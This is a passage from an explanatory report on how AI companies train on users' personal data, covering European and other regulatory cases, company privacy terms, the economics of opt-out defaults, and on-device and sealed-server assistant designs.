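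noyb disputed both the second and the third steps. It argued that Meta could ask for consent, and that even if only 10% of users agreed, their posts would suffice for learning European languages. The power law in the previous section gives a rough idea of the cost. With the illustrative exponent of 0.1, a tenth of the data means an error about 26% higher (10^0.1 ≈ 1.26). On those numbers, consent would not have been equally effective, but the gap would also be much smaller than the loss of 90% of the data suggests. Meta never had to show the court a measured figure for its own models.

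Many of the posts, noyb pointed out, dated from long before generative AI existed, so someone who shared holiday pictures in 2009 could not have expected this use. That seems right, and the court's reliance on opt-outs only partly answers the objection, because an opt-out protects people who notice the message and act in time. It does little for someone who appears in a friend's public photo but has no account where they would receive the notice.

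The Cologne court ruled in urgent proceedings after only a summary examination of the law, and other courts need not follow its ruling. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, rejected a Dutch foundation's request to stop the training. It found that the matter was not urgent enough and did not decide whether the training was lawful. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the EU's plans to rewrite these rules, notes that developers often rely on legitimate interests for training but that this has been legally contested.

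### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed legislation in November 2025 to settle the matter. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, would add an article to the GDPR allowing companies to use legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI.

The proposal is not yet law. The EU's governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can the Parliament, the governments and the Commission negotiate a final text. A separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026.

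The governments' version, Article 88bis, refers to the existing legitimate interests ground and keeps the right to object. It also leaves the definition of personal data unchanged. The Commission had wanted to narrow that definition, which would have taken some data outside the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments had opposed this since February. Their text would also allow sensitive data to be used in model training, subject to new safeguards.

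Supporters argue that companies need certainty to plan. Many already rely on legitimate interests as their legal ground for training, but each court may judge that ground differently. Ireland's European affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, said the package would cut compliance costs and increase competitiveness and innovation. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Commission has promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, not the AI article alone.

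Opponents expect the article to do more than confirm current practice. noyb's *AI*, a statement from two days after the vote, calls the article a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use nearly all the personal data they hold, including decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers. noyb also expects American companies to benefit most, since they hold the most data and have the money to exploit it. *Students are not for Data Mining* (ETUCE, 2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions, objects to the use of students' and teachers' data. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish finance opposed the use of personal data for AI without consent. The respondents apply such rules in their work, but they represent only one industry in one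 small country.

noyb and KIberblick disagree about what happens to the balancing step. noyb reads the article as a presumption that the company's interest wins. KIberblick describes it as a permission to rely on the existing ground, under which a company must still pass all three steps. If KIberblick's reading is correct, the article changes little for a case like Meta's, where regulators and a court had already accepted the ground. But a law that names AI training as an example of a legitimate interest would still make it harder for a regulator to refuse. noyb is right that the right to object adds nothing new, since the GDPR already contains it. The Commission's original draft went further, with an unconditional right to object.

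noyb also states that Germany supported the change, whereas Rudl reports that Germany voted against. Both could be true. The German objections in Rudl's account concern cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, so the government may have accepted the AI article and rejected the package.

### Ten developers and the UK regulator

By January 2026, the ICO had obtained changes to AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta (ICO, *We're influencing change to AI products and services*, 2026). On 8 October 2026, it announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data in training, or had promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that developers must identify a legal ground, be open about what they do, let people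 exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk.

The changes described so far are largely to documents. Privacy Laws &amp; Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, to explain why it processes their data at each stage of building a model. It also reports that Apple said it would add its purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documentation and written legitimate interests assessment. Better documents help people find out what happens to their data and give the regulator something to check, but none of these changes reduces the amount of personal data in a training set.

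In the same announcement, the ICO acknowledged that the way developers now train foundation models creates "technical challenges" for complying with UK data protection rules, an unusual concession for a regulator. It is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. A strict reading of the law would put much of the industry in breach, and the ICO has chosen to seek improvements and possibly a change in the law rather than order developers to stop.

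The ICO is less patient with companies that it thinks expose people to avoidable harm. X and X.AI are not on the list of ten because the ICO had already opened formal investigations into their use of personal data for Grok, X.AI's chatbot, and into Grok's potential to produce sexualised images and videos.

### Promises and deletion orders in the United States

An American company generally doesn't need a legal basis to train on its users' data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and breaking a privacy promise is deceptive. A company that promises nothing therefore has less to fear from the FTC than one that makes a strict promise and breaks it.

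In 2021, the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company had led users to believe that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they switched the feature on, but it was on by default for most users. It had also said it would delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. It used some users' photos to develop face recognition technology. The settlement made the company delete the photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived from them, and the models and algorithms it had developed with them.

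An order to delete a model hurts a developer more than an order to delete only the training data, because the data has already been used to train the model. The FTC imposed a similar order in 2022 on the company formerly called Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle government allegations that it had kept children's voice recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant, indefinitely and had failed to honour parents' deletion requests. The settlement barred Amazon from creating or improving products with the recordings it had to delete.

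In February 2024, FTC staff warned in nonbinding guidance that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. A company has much more freedom if it gives clear notice and applies the new terms only to new data. The FTC did not demand that every company ask for consent.

Some US states regulate how companies collect and use personal data. California lets residents have their personal data deleted and requires companies' use of it to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it. Maryland limits collection to what a company needs to provide the product a customer asked for, which makes it hard to gather extra data just for training. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to state in their privacy notices whether they use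 personal data to train large language models. None of these states generally requires consent to train on ordinary user data, so American users usually have to find out about the practice and look for a way to opt out.

### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil's regulator reached an outcome close to Ireland's, but it began by threatening fines. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' public posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of delay. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, provide a simple way to object, and leave out minors' accounts. Regulators in both countries stopped the training until they obtained better notice and an easier way to object, then let it proceed on an opt-out basis.

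Regulators are stricter about private messages, as a South Korean case shows. Scatter Lab ran apps that analysed people's private chats for relationship advice. It used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to build Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman, which it released in December 2020. Users soon found Iruda repeating apparently real names and addresses. The company's privacy policy had mentioned developing new services, but the Korean regulator decided in 2021 that people who had uploaded chats for relationship advice could not have expected them to be used in a chatbot. It fined the company about 103 million won (roughly $90,000). The decision applied the principle of purpose limitation to private chats, which are much closer to private email than Meta's public posts are.

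### Removing a person from a trained model

A company can delete an email from its servers in seconds, but can't easily delete it from a model. Training changes the parameters in many small steps. If θ₀ stands for the parameters at the start and θ_T for those after T steps, then in the simplest form of training

θ_T = θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where η is the step size and g_t is the adjustment that the data in step t calls for. It might seem that a developer could undo an email used in step k by adding back its share of g_k. However, each adjustment depends on the parameters at that moment. Once g_k has shifted them, every later adjustment comes out slightly different, so the email's influence extends into steps that never used it. To get the model that would have existed without the email, the developer has to go back to step k and repeat everything after it. For a large model that can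 cost many millions of dollars, and new requests keep arriving.

Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model so that it no longer reproduces the unwanted text. It is hard to prove that these methods have worked, because prompting a model can't rule out memorisation. A developer that has published its model's parameters, as Meta has with its Llama models, also can't alter the copies others have downloaded. The ICO accepts that removing data from a trained model remains an open problem (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

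European regulators disagree about whether the right to erasure applies to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so people can demand changes to its output or to the training set but not to the model. The EDPB rejects that as a general rule and assesses models case by case. A California law in effect since 2025 takes a similar direction to the EDPB, stating that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it.

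Regulators accept substitutes for retraining. France's authority, the CNIL, advised in 2025 that a developer should retrain where that is proportionate, and may otherwise filter the model's output so that it doesn't reveal the person's data. The developer can also remove the data from its training set before training the next model. A filter is quick and cheap, but it leaves the data in the parameters and can block the names of other people. In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that its responses broke off whenever they reached the name "David Mayer", which many people share. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

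If a model was trained unlawfully, Opinion 28/2024 allows regulators to order the deletion of part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself when a milder order would not be enough. But if the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the original breach does not make its later use unlawful. A regulator is unlikely to destroy a model that millions of people use because of one person's complaint, so objecting before training begins is far more effective than requesting erasure afterwards.

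## How do companies decide whether to train on their customers' data?

The law leaves much of this decision to the company. In the United States, and on certain conditions in the EU and Brazil, a company can train on its customers' data unless they object. It can also ask for permission first, or promise not to train on the data at all. Each addition of data improves the product less than the last, while collecting it reduces trust, adds legal risk and makes some customers leave. Companies don't publish how they weigh these effects, but a small calculation shows which quantities matter.

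### A worked example with 100 million users

Suppose a company with 100 million users is choosing between opt-in and opt-out. Every input below is an assumption, picked to keep the arithmetic simple:

- Under opt-in, 10% of users let the company train on their data. Under opt-out, 80% do.
- The product's error follows the power law for diminishing returns, error ∝ n^(−β), with β = 0.1.
- The company makes a profit of $20 a year per user. Profit per user rises by about 0.1% for each 1% fall in error. As a formula, profit ∝ error^(−ε) with ε = 0.1.
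- A share s of users leaves because of the opt-out default and would have stayed under opt-in.

Opt-out gives the company eight times as much data. Its error falls to 8^(−0.1) ≈ 0.81 of what it would have been, and profit per user rises by a factor of 8^(0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 1.021. The gain disappears when departures exactly offset it:

(1 − s) × 8^(βε) = 1, so s = 1 − 8^(−βε) ≈ 0.021

The company therefore gains overall if fewer than about 2.1 million people leave. Losing their data as well barely changes the result.

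Legal risk lowers the share of users a company can lose before training on their data stops being worthwhile. If no users leave, the company gains 2.1% of $2 billion, or $42 million a year. If it expects lawyers, regulators' demands and possible fines to cost $10 million a year, losing about 1.6% of its users would cancel the rest of the gain. The GDPR's maximum fine for a large company is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which for this company would be at least $80 million, or nearly two years' gain.

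The next table shows what share of users would have to leave to cancel the gain for other values of the two main assumptions, leaving out legal costs.

| β | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 26.8% |

ε should be high in a market where customers switch to whichever product is slightly better, as programmers might between coding tools, and low for a feature that comes free with a phone and that few people would switch phones over. The same company could therefore sensibly train on user data in one product and not in another. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of users, so it is the same for a start-up as for a large company, except that legal costs are partly fixed and weigh more on the start-up.

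Lost trust also has effects that are less visible than customers leaving. Someone who stays but stops asking a chatbot about their health or their boss gets less from it, and the company loses those conversations as training data.

### What one person's data reveals about other people

The calculation assumes that people who mind will leave or object, but economists have a reason to think too few do. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from people who resemble one another, so each person's data also reveals something about the others.

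Take two people, each of whom would lose $10 worth of privacy if the platform knew everything about them (the dollar figures are invented). Let ρ be the correlation between their characteristics. If these are normally distributed and the platform measures them exactly, knowing one person accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in the other. Once the first person has shared their data, the second has only

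$10 × (1 − ρ²)

of privacy left to protect. With ρ = 0.9, that is $1.90, so the second person will sell for $1.90. If the first expects the second to share, the same reasoning applies to them. The platform pays $3.80 in total for data whose disclosure costs the two people $20. If the data is worth $10 to the platform, it makes $6.20, but the deal leaves the three of them together $10 worse off.

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) studies a broker that buys people's data and resells it to firms. In the model, the broker can buy data cheaply because each person's data also helps predict how others will behave. It does best by removing people's identities while selling precise information about overall demand. AI companies often stress that they disconnect chats from users' accounts before training, but they lose little by doing so if they want patterns across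 users.

Email contains a lot of data about other people, since they write most of the text in a user's inbox. But training also benefits others, because a correction from one user can improve the model for everyone. In the worked example, one more participant among 80 million reduces the error by about one part in 800 million. A user who opts out will never notice so small a difference, and so has no selfish reason to take part. People deciding for themselves therefore ignore both a harm and a benefit to others. Whether the harm or the benefit is larger depends on how sensitive the data is and how much of it the model memorises, so the theory can't establish that too many people share their chats for training.

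### Promises to customers who can't easily leave

A promise not to train is worth most to a company while people are still choosing a product. A few years later, they have a long chat history and settled habits, so switching is a nuisance. In the example, suppose 5% of users would never have signed up under opt-out, but only 1% would leave once they depend on the product. The 2.1% threshold lies between the two, so the company profits most by promising first and changing the policy later. If customers foresee this, they will trust all such promises less, even from companies that intend to keep them.

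Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used to train on consumers' chats only if they submitted feedback, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). heise online's *Opt-out required* notes that this set the company apart from its competitors.

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on the chats and coding sessions of people with Free, Pro and Max accounts if they allowed it (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users got a pop-up, which *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) describes as having a prominent "Accept" button and a much smaller toggle for training, already set to "On". Anyone who pressed the button without touching the toggle accepted both the new terms and the training.

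Users could at first put off the decision until 28 September, a deadline Anthropic later moved to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, they had to choose to keep using Claude. The new policy covers new chats and any old ones that a user resumes. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if training is on, and still for 30 days if it is off. It does not use deleted conversations for future training. Users can change the setting at any time, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* warns that their data stays in models already trained and in training that has already begun.

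Anthropic presents its revised policy on training on users' chats as giving them a choice, but *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out. The new arrangement was somewhere between the two. An ordinary opt-out would have let Anthropic train on the chats of people who never responded, but Anthropic required users to answer, with consent already selected. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, so a company that asks this way in Europe needs another legal ground. Wheeler reports that the revised policy refers to a "legitimate interest".

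The change fits the theory about locked-in customers, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic acted for that reason. Its main rivals were already training on consumers' chats, and a company short of data has a reason to change its policy whether or not its customers can leave.

### Google's changes of June and October 2026

Google's June 2026 change to what it saves and trains on is easy to confuse with its October 2026 change, which concerned advertising.

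In June, Google emailed users about new settings for Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. Personalized Recommendations controls whether Google tailors results to them. Search Services History controls whether Google saves what they do in these services. When Search Services History is on, Google may train generative models on a person's history, which can now include the images, files, audio and video they used in a search. Examples include a photo taken to identify a plant and a recording of someone practising Spanish in Translate. Users can untick a "Save media" box and keep the rest of their history. According to Euronews, the policy excludes Google Photos.

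Сизов (2026), in *Кожен хто користуєтся Google*, a Ukrainian article, describes the new search setting as on by default. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* says the setting copies each person's choice under the older control, Web & App Activity. This respects people who had refused. But someone who had left their history on years ago to get better search suggestions had not decided anything about training AI on their photographs.

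According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the company disconnects the data from people's accounts before training on it and can then keep it for up to four years. Human reviewers may read queries and AI responses, but Google asks permission before it shows people's media to outside reviewers. Switching the setting off affects only future activity, so Google can still use past history that the user hasn't deleted.

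Google used to promise in its privacy policy, without exception, that it did not base personalised ads on people's content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The version that took effect on 16 October makes an exception for people who choose to make that data available to Google services that carry such ads. Sood (2026) first reported the change in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*.

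The exception mainly affects people who turn on Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini and AI Mode (the chatbot version of Google Search) use information from the apps they have connected. If someone asks for restaurants near their hotel, AI Mode can find the booking in Gmail. TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026) reports that Google may not use the inbox itself to choose ads, but may use the summaries, excerpts and inferences that AI Mode draws from it and other connected content. Advertisers can't see the content, and Google still rules out targeting by health, religion or sexual orientation. Google stopped scanning free Gmail accounts for advertising in 2017, so the exception partly reverses a nine-year-old decision.

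Connecting Gmail to Search also affects training, under separate terms. Google does not train directly on the inbox, but it does train on the summaries and excerpts that its models produce from emails to answer a question. When an email is short or particularly relevant, "the summary may just be the email", so its full text can enter a training set, although Google tries to reduce the personal information first.

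Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* similarly rules out training models outside Google Photos directly on images in a user's library, but allows training them on summaries and inferences once the user connects Google Photos to another service.

### The companies' terms compared

OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out applies only to new conversations. Gemini's equivalent setting is Keep activity, which Google describes in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The table compares these terms with Anthropic's.

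| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini Apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumers' chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user's training setting is on | Yes, while Keep activity is on |
| Keeps chats for | As long as they are in the user's history, and up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |
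| Review of chats | Staff and contractors may read them for safety, support, legal reasons, and model improvement unless the user opts out | Safety review of flagged chats, even with training off | Reviewers read a subset to improve services; safety review continues with Keep activity off |
| Advertising | Does not share chats with advertisers | No ads in Claude | Does not use Gemini chats to show ads |
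| Business accounts | No training by default | Outside the 2025 change | Separate terms; no training on Google Cloud customers' prompts |

OpenAI's and Google's promises about advertising differ more than they seem to. OpenAI promises not to share conversations with advertisers, but this would still let it choose ads itself based on what someone is discussing. Google promises not to use Gemini chats to show ads, but it may use Search history for both ads and training. A company can therefore train on a conversation without using it for ads, or use it for ads without training on it, and a user who wants to prevent both may have to change two settings.

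Refusing training also means giving up more features in some products than in others. Turning off Google's Keep activity setting disconnects Gemini from Gmail and other Workspace apps, and from the remote browser it uses for longer tasks. People who want those features have to leave on a setting that also permits training, whatever their views on training. OpenAI offers a separate control for model improvement, so users can refuse training and still keep their chat history.

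Feedback is a common exception to training opt-outs. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, if someone presses thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Feedback in Gemini can include the previous 24 hours of chats even with Keep activity off, along with files and content from connected apps. Users who have opted out of training may not expect a click on a feedback button to share so much data.

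Meta and Microsoft also train on consumers' conversations with their assistants. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would train on Copilot conversations unless users opted out, and that it would exclude people signed in with a work account. Under its 2025 consumer terms, it kept Copilot conversations for 18 months by default. Meta's AI terms set no comparable limit on retention and allow both automated and human review of conversations. When Meta began this training, it did not offer Americans the right to object that Europeans have. In December 2025, it began using these conversations to personalise content and ads, with exceptions for the EU, the UK and South Korea. Meta promised not to train on the prompts of developers who used its Llama models through its own paid service.

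A Stanford study of six leading American developers found that all six trained on people's chats and that some did not let consumers opt out (summarised in Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*).

### Why business customers get a stronger promise

Price alone does not explain why companies treat consumers and business customers differently. Anthropic's 2025 change covers paid Pro and Max accounts as well as free ones, and OpenAI treats individual subscribers as consumers too. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, unless the customer agrees. A developer who spends a few dollars on the API therefore gets a stronger privacy default than someone with an expensive personal subscription.

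Confidentiality is one reason a company may decide not to train on its business customers' data. A law firm owes confidentiality to its clients and a hospital owes it to its patients, while a manufacturer has designs that it doesn't want a rival's chatbot to reproduce. These customers have lawyers read the terms, and the seller can lose thousands of accounts if a single customer refuses them.

A customer with 10,000 employees might bring in $3 million of profit a year. Under the worked example's assumptions, adding 10,000 people's data to that of 80 million lowers the error by 0.1 × 10,000 / 80,000,000, or about 0.00125%. That is worth roughly $2,500 a year to the company, far too little to justify risking the contract. Data from 10,000 consumers would be worth the same, but the company risks less by using it, because those consumers bring in only $200,000 and don't all leave together over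 a clause in the terms. This estimate assumes that business data is no more informative than the average chat, and records of expert work could be worth a good deal more.

Employers are also less likely than individuals to undervalue the data. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each person ignores what their data reveals about others. An employer that decides for its whole workforce bears much of the harm from such disclosures itself, because a leak from one employee's documents exposes the business.

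European law gives companies another reason not to train on business customers' data. An AI company that handles personal data for a business customer usually acts as a "processor", which may use the data only on the customer's instructions. Anthropic describes itself as a processor for some of its commercial work. A processor that trained on the data for its own purposes would become responsible for that use and need its own legal ground for it.

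Companies promise by default not to train on business customers' data, but customers can waive this. OpenAI lets organisations share their API inputs and outputs, and in 2025 it offered some of them free daily use in return, which amounts to paying for the data. Companies don't need to pay for consumers' chats as long as most people keep the default setting, which allows training. Schools also get a stronger promise than consumers, at least from Google, which does not train generative models on the search history of education accounts, according to its *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*.

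### What people choose, and what they will pay

The worked example assumes a gap between 10% and 80%, and defaults have produced large gaps in experiments too. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people who had completed an online survey whether they wanted to hear about other surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be notified, while about 96% ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to avoid being notified. The gap may be different for letting a company train on one's chats, which is a much bigger matter than being told about surveys.

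Defaults also change what people will give up for privacy. In a field experiment reported in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that they could use anonymously or a $12 card that linked their purchases to their names, then let them swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it and so gave up $2 for privacy. Of those who started with the $12 card, only about 10% swapped. A company can't take a single price for privacy from these results, because the price depends on what people think they already have.

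People's stated views on privacy predict their behaviour poorly. For *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker asked MIT students for their friends' email addresses. Students who were offered a free pizza were more willing to give real ones, including those who had said they cared about privacy. But some people will pay for privacy when the choice is clear. In a laboratory study by Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), participants who saw privacy ratings beside search results paid about 60 cents more on a $15 purchase to use a more protective shop.

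There is little evidence on how many people refuse to let companies train AI on their data. Cursor has said that about half its users have privacy mode on, which keeps their code out of training. That is far more than the 20% who refuse in the worked example, but Cursor turns the mode on automatically for members of teams, and programmers often work on code that belongs to an employer. A survey of German users that noyb commissioned in 2025 found that only 7% wanted Meta to train on their data. But noyb was fighting Meta over this at the time, and some people who don't want their data used will still accept it. The large chatbot companies have not published their opt-out rates, although each must know its own.

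If few users opt out, some of the rest may not mind, while others may not have noticed the setting or may believe that objecting is pointless. These groups would react differently to a scandal, so a company that assumes none of them mind will underestimate how many customers it could lose.

### Who agrees, and what the model learns from them

People who agree to share their data are not a random sample. Suppose 20% of the 100 million users are programmers, who like trying new things, and 30% of them opt in, compared with 5% of everyone else. The total is still 10 million people, but 6 million of them are programmers, so programmers supply 60% of the data.

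Suppose that under opt-out, 70% of programmers and 82.5% of everyone else take part, or 80% overall. The number of programmers contributing data rises from 6 million to 14 million, and the number of other contributors rises from 4 million to 66 million. If each group's error depends only on its own data and β is 0.1, the error falls by 8% for programmers and by 24% for everyone else. The larger dataset mostly benefits the people who seldom volunteer. These participation rates are also assumptions, and in practice some of what a model learns from one group helps the other.

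A developer can partly correct for a skewed sample by giving more weight to the under-represented group. Here it would count each non-programmer's data twice and each programmer's by a third, so that the weighted data matches the user base. The cost is precision. For estimating an average, such as how often summaries go wrong, the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

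(6 × ⅓ + 4 × 2)² / (6 × (⅓)² + 4 × 2²) = 100 / 16.67 ≈ 6 million

After weighting, the 10 million volunteers provide about as much information as 6 million chosen at random.

Weighting only works for differences that the company can see. It may know which users program, but not which ones avoid writing about a divorce because they distrust the company. Aridor, Che and Salz, in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2020), found such a hidden difference on travel websites after the GDPR took effect. A data company could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could track the remaining ones for longer. The likely reason is that people who used to delete their cookies, and so kept reappearing as new visitors, now refused tracking altogether.

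A larger sample isn't always more representative. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023), Lin and Strulov-Shlain asked Facebook users what payment they would want for their data, and varied the default and the suggested prices. The presentation that brings in the most data can make the sample more skewed if it mainly sways people who were already inclined to share, or less skewed if it persuades nearly everyone. This gives companies a technical reason, besides wanting more data, to prefer a default with very high participation. The same reason applies to any opt-in scheme, including the one Apple introduced in 2026.

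Even when most customers allow training on their chats, the data can have gaps because people can hold back individual conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer temporary or incognito chats that are not used for training. Someone may use ordinary chats for recipes and a temporary one for a frightening diagnosis, where a bad answer would do more harm. The company then has plenty of data from that person but almost none on the requests where its model most needs to improve. It could pay a varied group of people to share such conversations, but those who most want to keep them private would still be missing.

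## How can an assistant use personal data that its maker cannot read?

A company that has promised not to read its users' messages can still build an assistant that answers questions about them. The assistant does as much as it can on the user's device. For more demanding tasks, it sends the relevant data to a server where the company can't read it. The user gets answers based on their messages, but the company doesn't get the record of requests and reactions that Cursor and OpenAI learn from.

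### Finding one message on a phone

Suppose someone asks their phone, "When does my mother's flight land?" The answer is in a text from last week: "Thursday, in at 18:40." The phone holds tens of thousands of messages, far too many for a model to read for every question.

The phone therefore builds an index in advance. A small model turns each message and email into an embedding, and the phone stores it along with the sender, the date and some keywords. When the question comes, the phone computes its embedding too and compares the two:

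similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a stored item. The result is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. The mother's text can score well without containing "mother" or "flight", and the address book shows which sender is the mother. The phone puts the best few matches before the question, and the model writes its answer from them, a method called retrieval. If retrieval misses the text, or finds the one about last year's visit, even an excellent model will give the wrong time.

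According to *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (Ahmed, 2026), Apple's new assistant can look through messages, emails and photos, for instance to find tickets for a film that a friend mentioned. It uses models on the phone where it can and Apple's sealed servers for harder requests.

The flight may also be late, and the phone has to get that information from an outside source. A service that looks up live arrivals needs at least the flight number. But for some fixed databases, Apple uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method described in its Apple Intelligence privacy notice, which lets a phone fetch an entry without revealing to the server which one. Apple uses it to find ready-made images and emoji that match what someone types.

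### Memory, battery and model size

Apple's current models for phones show how tight the limits are. According to Apple, the standard model has 3 billion parameters. A larger model, for its most capable devices, has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

If each parameter takes four bits, the 3-billion-parameter model would fill 1.5 GB of memory and the 20-billion-parameter model would fill 10 GB. Four bits is an assumption, since developers compress models to different degrees. On a phone with 12 GB of memory, the larger model would leave only 2 GB for the operating system and apps. Apple therefore keeps that model in flash storage, where the phone also stores photos and apps, and loads only the active part into memory. At four bits per parameter, that part would take 0.5 to 2 GB.

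Flash storage is much slower than memory, and most models that use only some of their parameters make a new selection for each token. If a phone had to load 1 GB from flash for every token at 2 GB a second, a 100-token answer would take 50 seconds. Apple's model selects its parameters when it reads the prompt and changes the selection only occasionally, so the user waits mainly at the start.

Battery life matters more for long tasks than for single questions. Suppose the phone draws 5 watts while the model runs and has a 13 watt-hour battery. Answering a question about a flight in ten seconds would use about 0.1% of the charge, while reorganising a mailbox for an hour would use 38%.

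The most demanding requests need a model too large for any phone. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest model behind Siri has 1.2 trillion parameters, which would take up 600 GB at four bits each.

Users have had little control over when a request leaves their device. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software to see where each task ran. On a 2025 version of macOS, a local model wrote the short previews in the inbox, but a server wrote the summaries that users asked for. The system made this choice without telling the user and had no setting to keep everything local. Apple has since added a pop-up that asks permission for features that send data to Google's servers (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features*). Users can also turn on and export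 a log of the requests that leave their device.

### Adapters, retrieval and stored memories

Retrieval gives a model facts about its user. An adapter changes how the model behaves, by adding a small correction to its parameters. If W is one of the model's large tables of parameters, with d rows and d columns, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The developer leaves W alone and trains only B and A. With d = 2,048 and r = 16, the full table has about 4.2 million numbers and the adapter about 65,000, or 1.6% as many. This is called a low-rank update because r, the rank, is small. It saves memory because a device can keep one large model and swap in adapters of a few megabytes.

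Apple uses adapters to fit its image model to particular editing tasks, and every user gets the same ones. A phone could in principle train a personal adapter on its owner's data overnight, without sending that data anywhere.

Many assistants also keep memories, such as the note "Her mother lives in Lisbon". Memories and retrieval both put text in the model's context, so they suit facts. An adapter trained last month can't contain details of Thursday's flight, and training a model on one message doesn't reliably make it recall that message. Adapters suit habits better, such as how someone writes to their mother or how long they like answers to be. Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiment with a simulated user suggests that learning such habits may not take much data.

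The methods also differ in how easily a user can correct them. Deleting a message removes it from retrieval as soon as the index updates, and people can read a memory and erase it. Nobody can read an adapter, but the phone can discard it and train another, which takes far less computation than retraining a model that millions of people share. The phone also has to train a new adapter whenever the maker releases a new base model, because B and A only fit the old W. An adapter can also get worse by learning from failures mistaken for successes, as Kongsilp's phone-sized models did. If that happened on a private phone, the maker could not detect it.

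### How a sealed server works

Encryption protects a message on its way to a server, but a model needs readable text. Cryptographers' methods for computing on encrypted data can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Google's system by the security firm NCC Group.

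Companies therefore use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose operator can't read the data inside. A typical system, such as the one in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), works like this:

1. The processor encrypts the sealed area's memory with keys that it never reveals to the rest of the machine. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.
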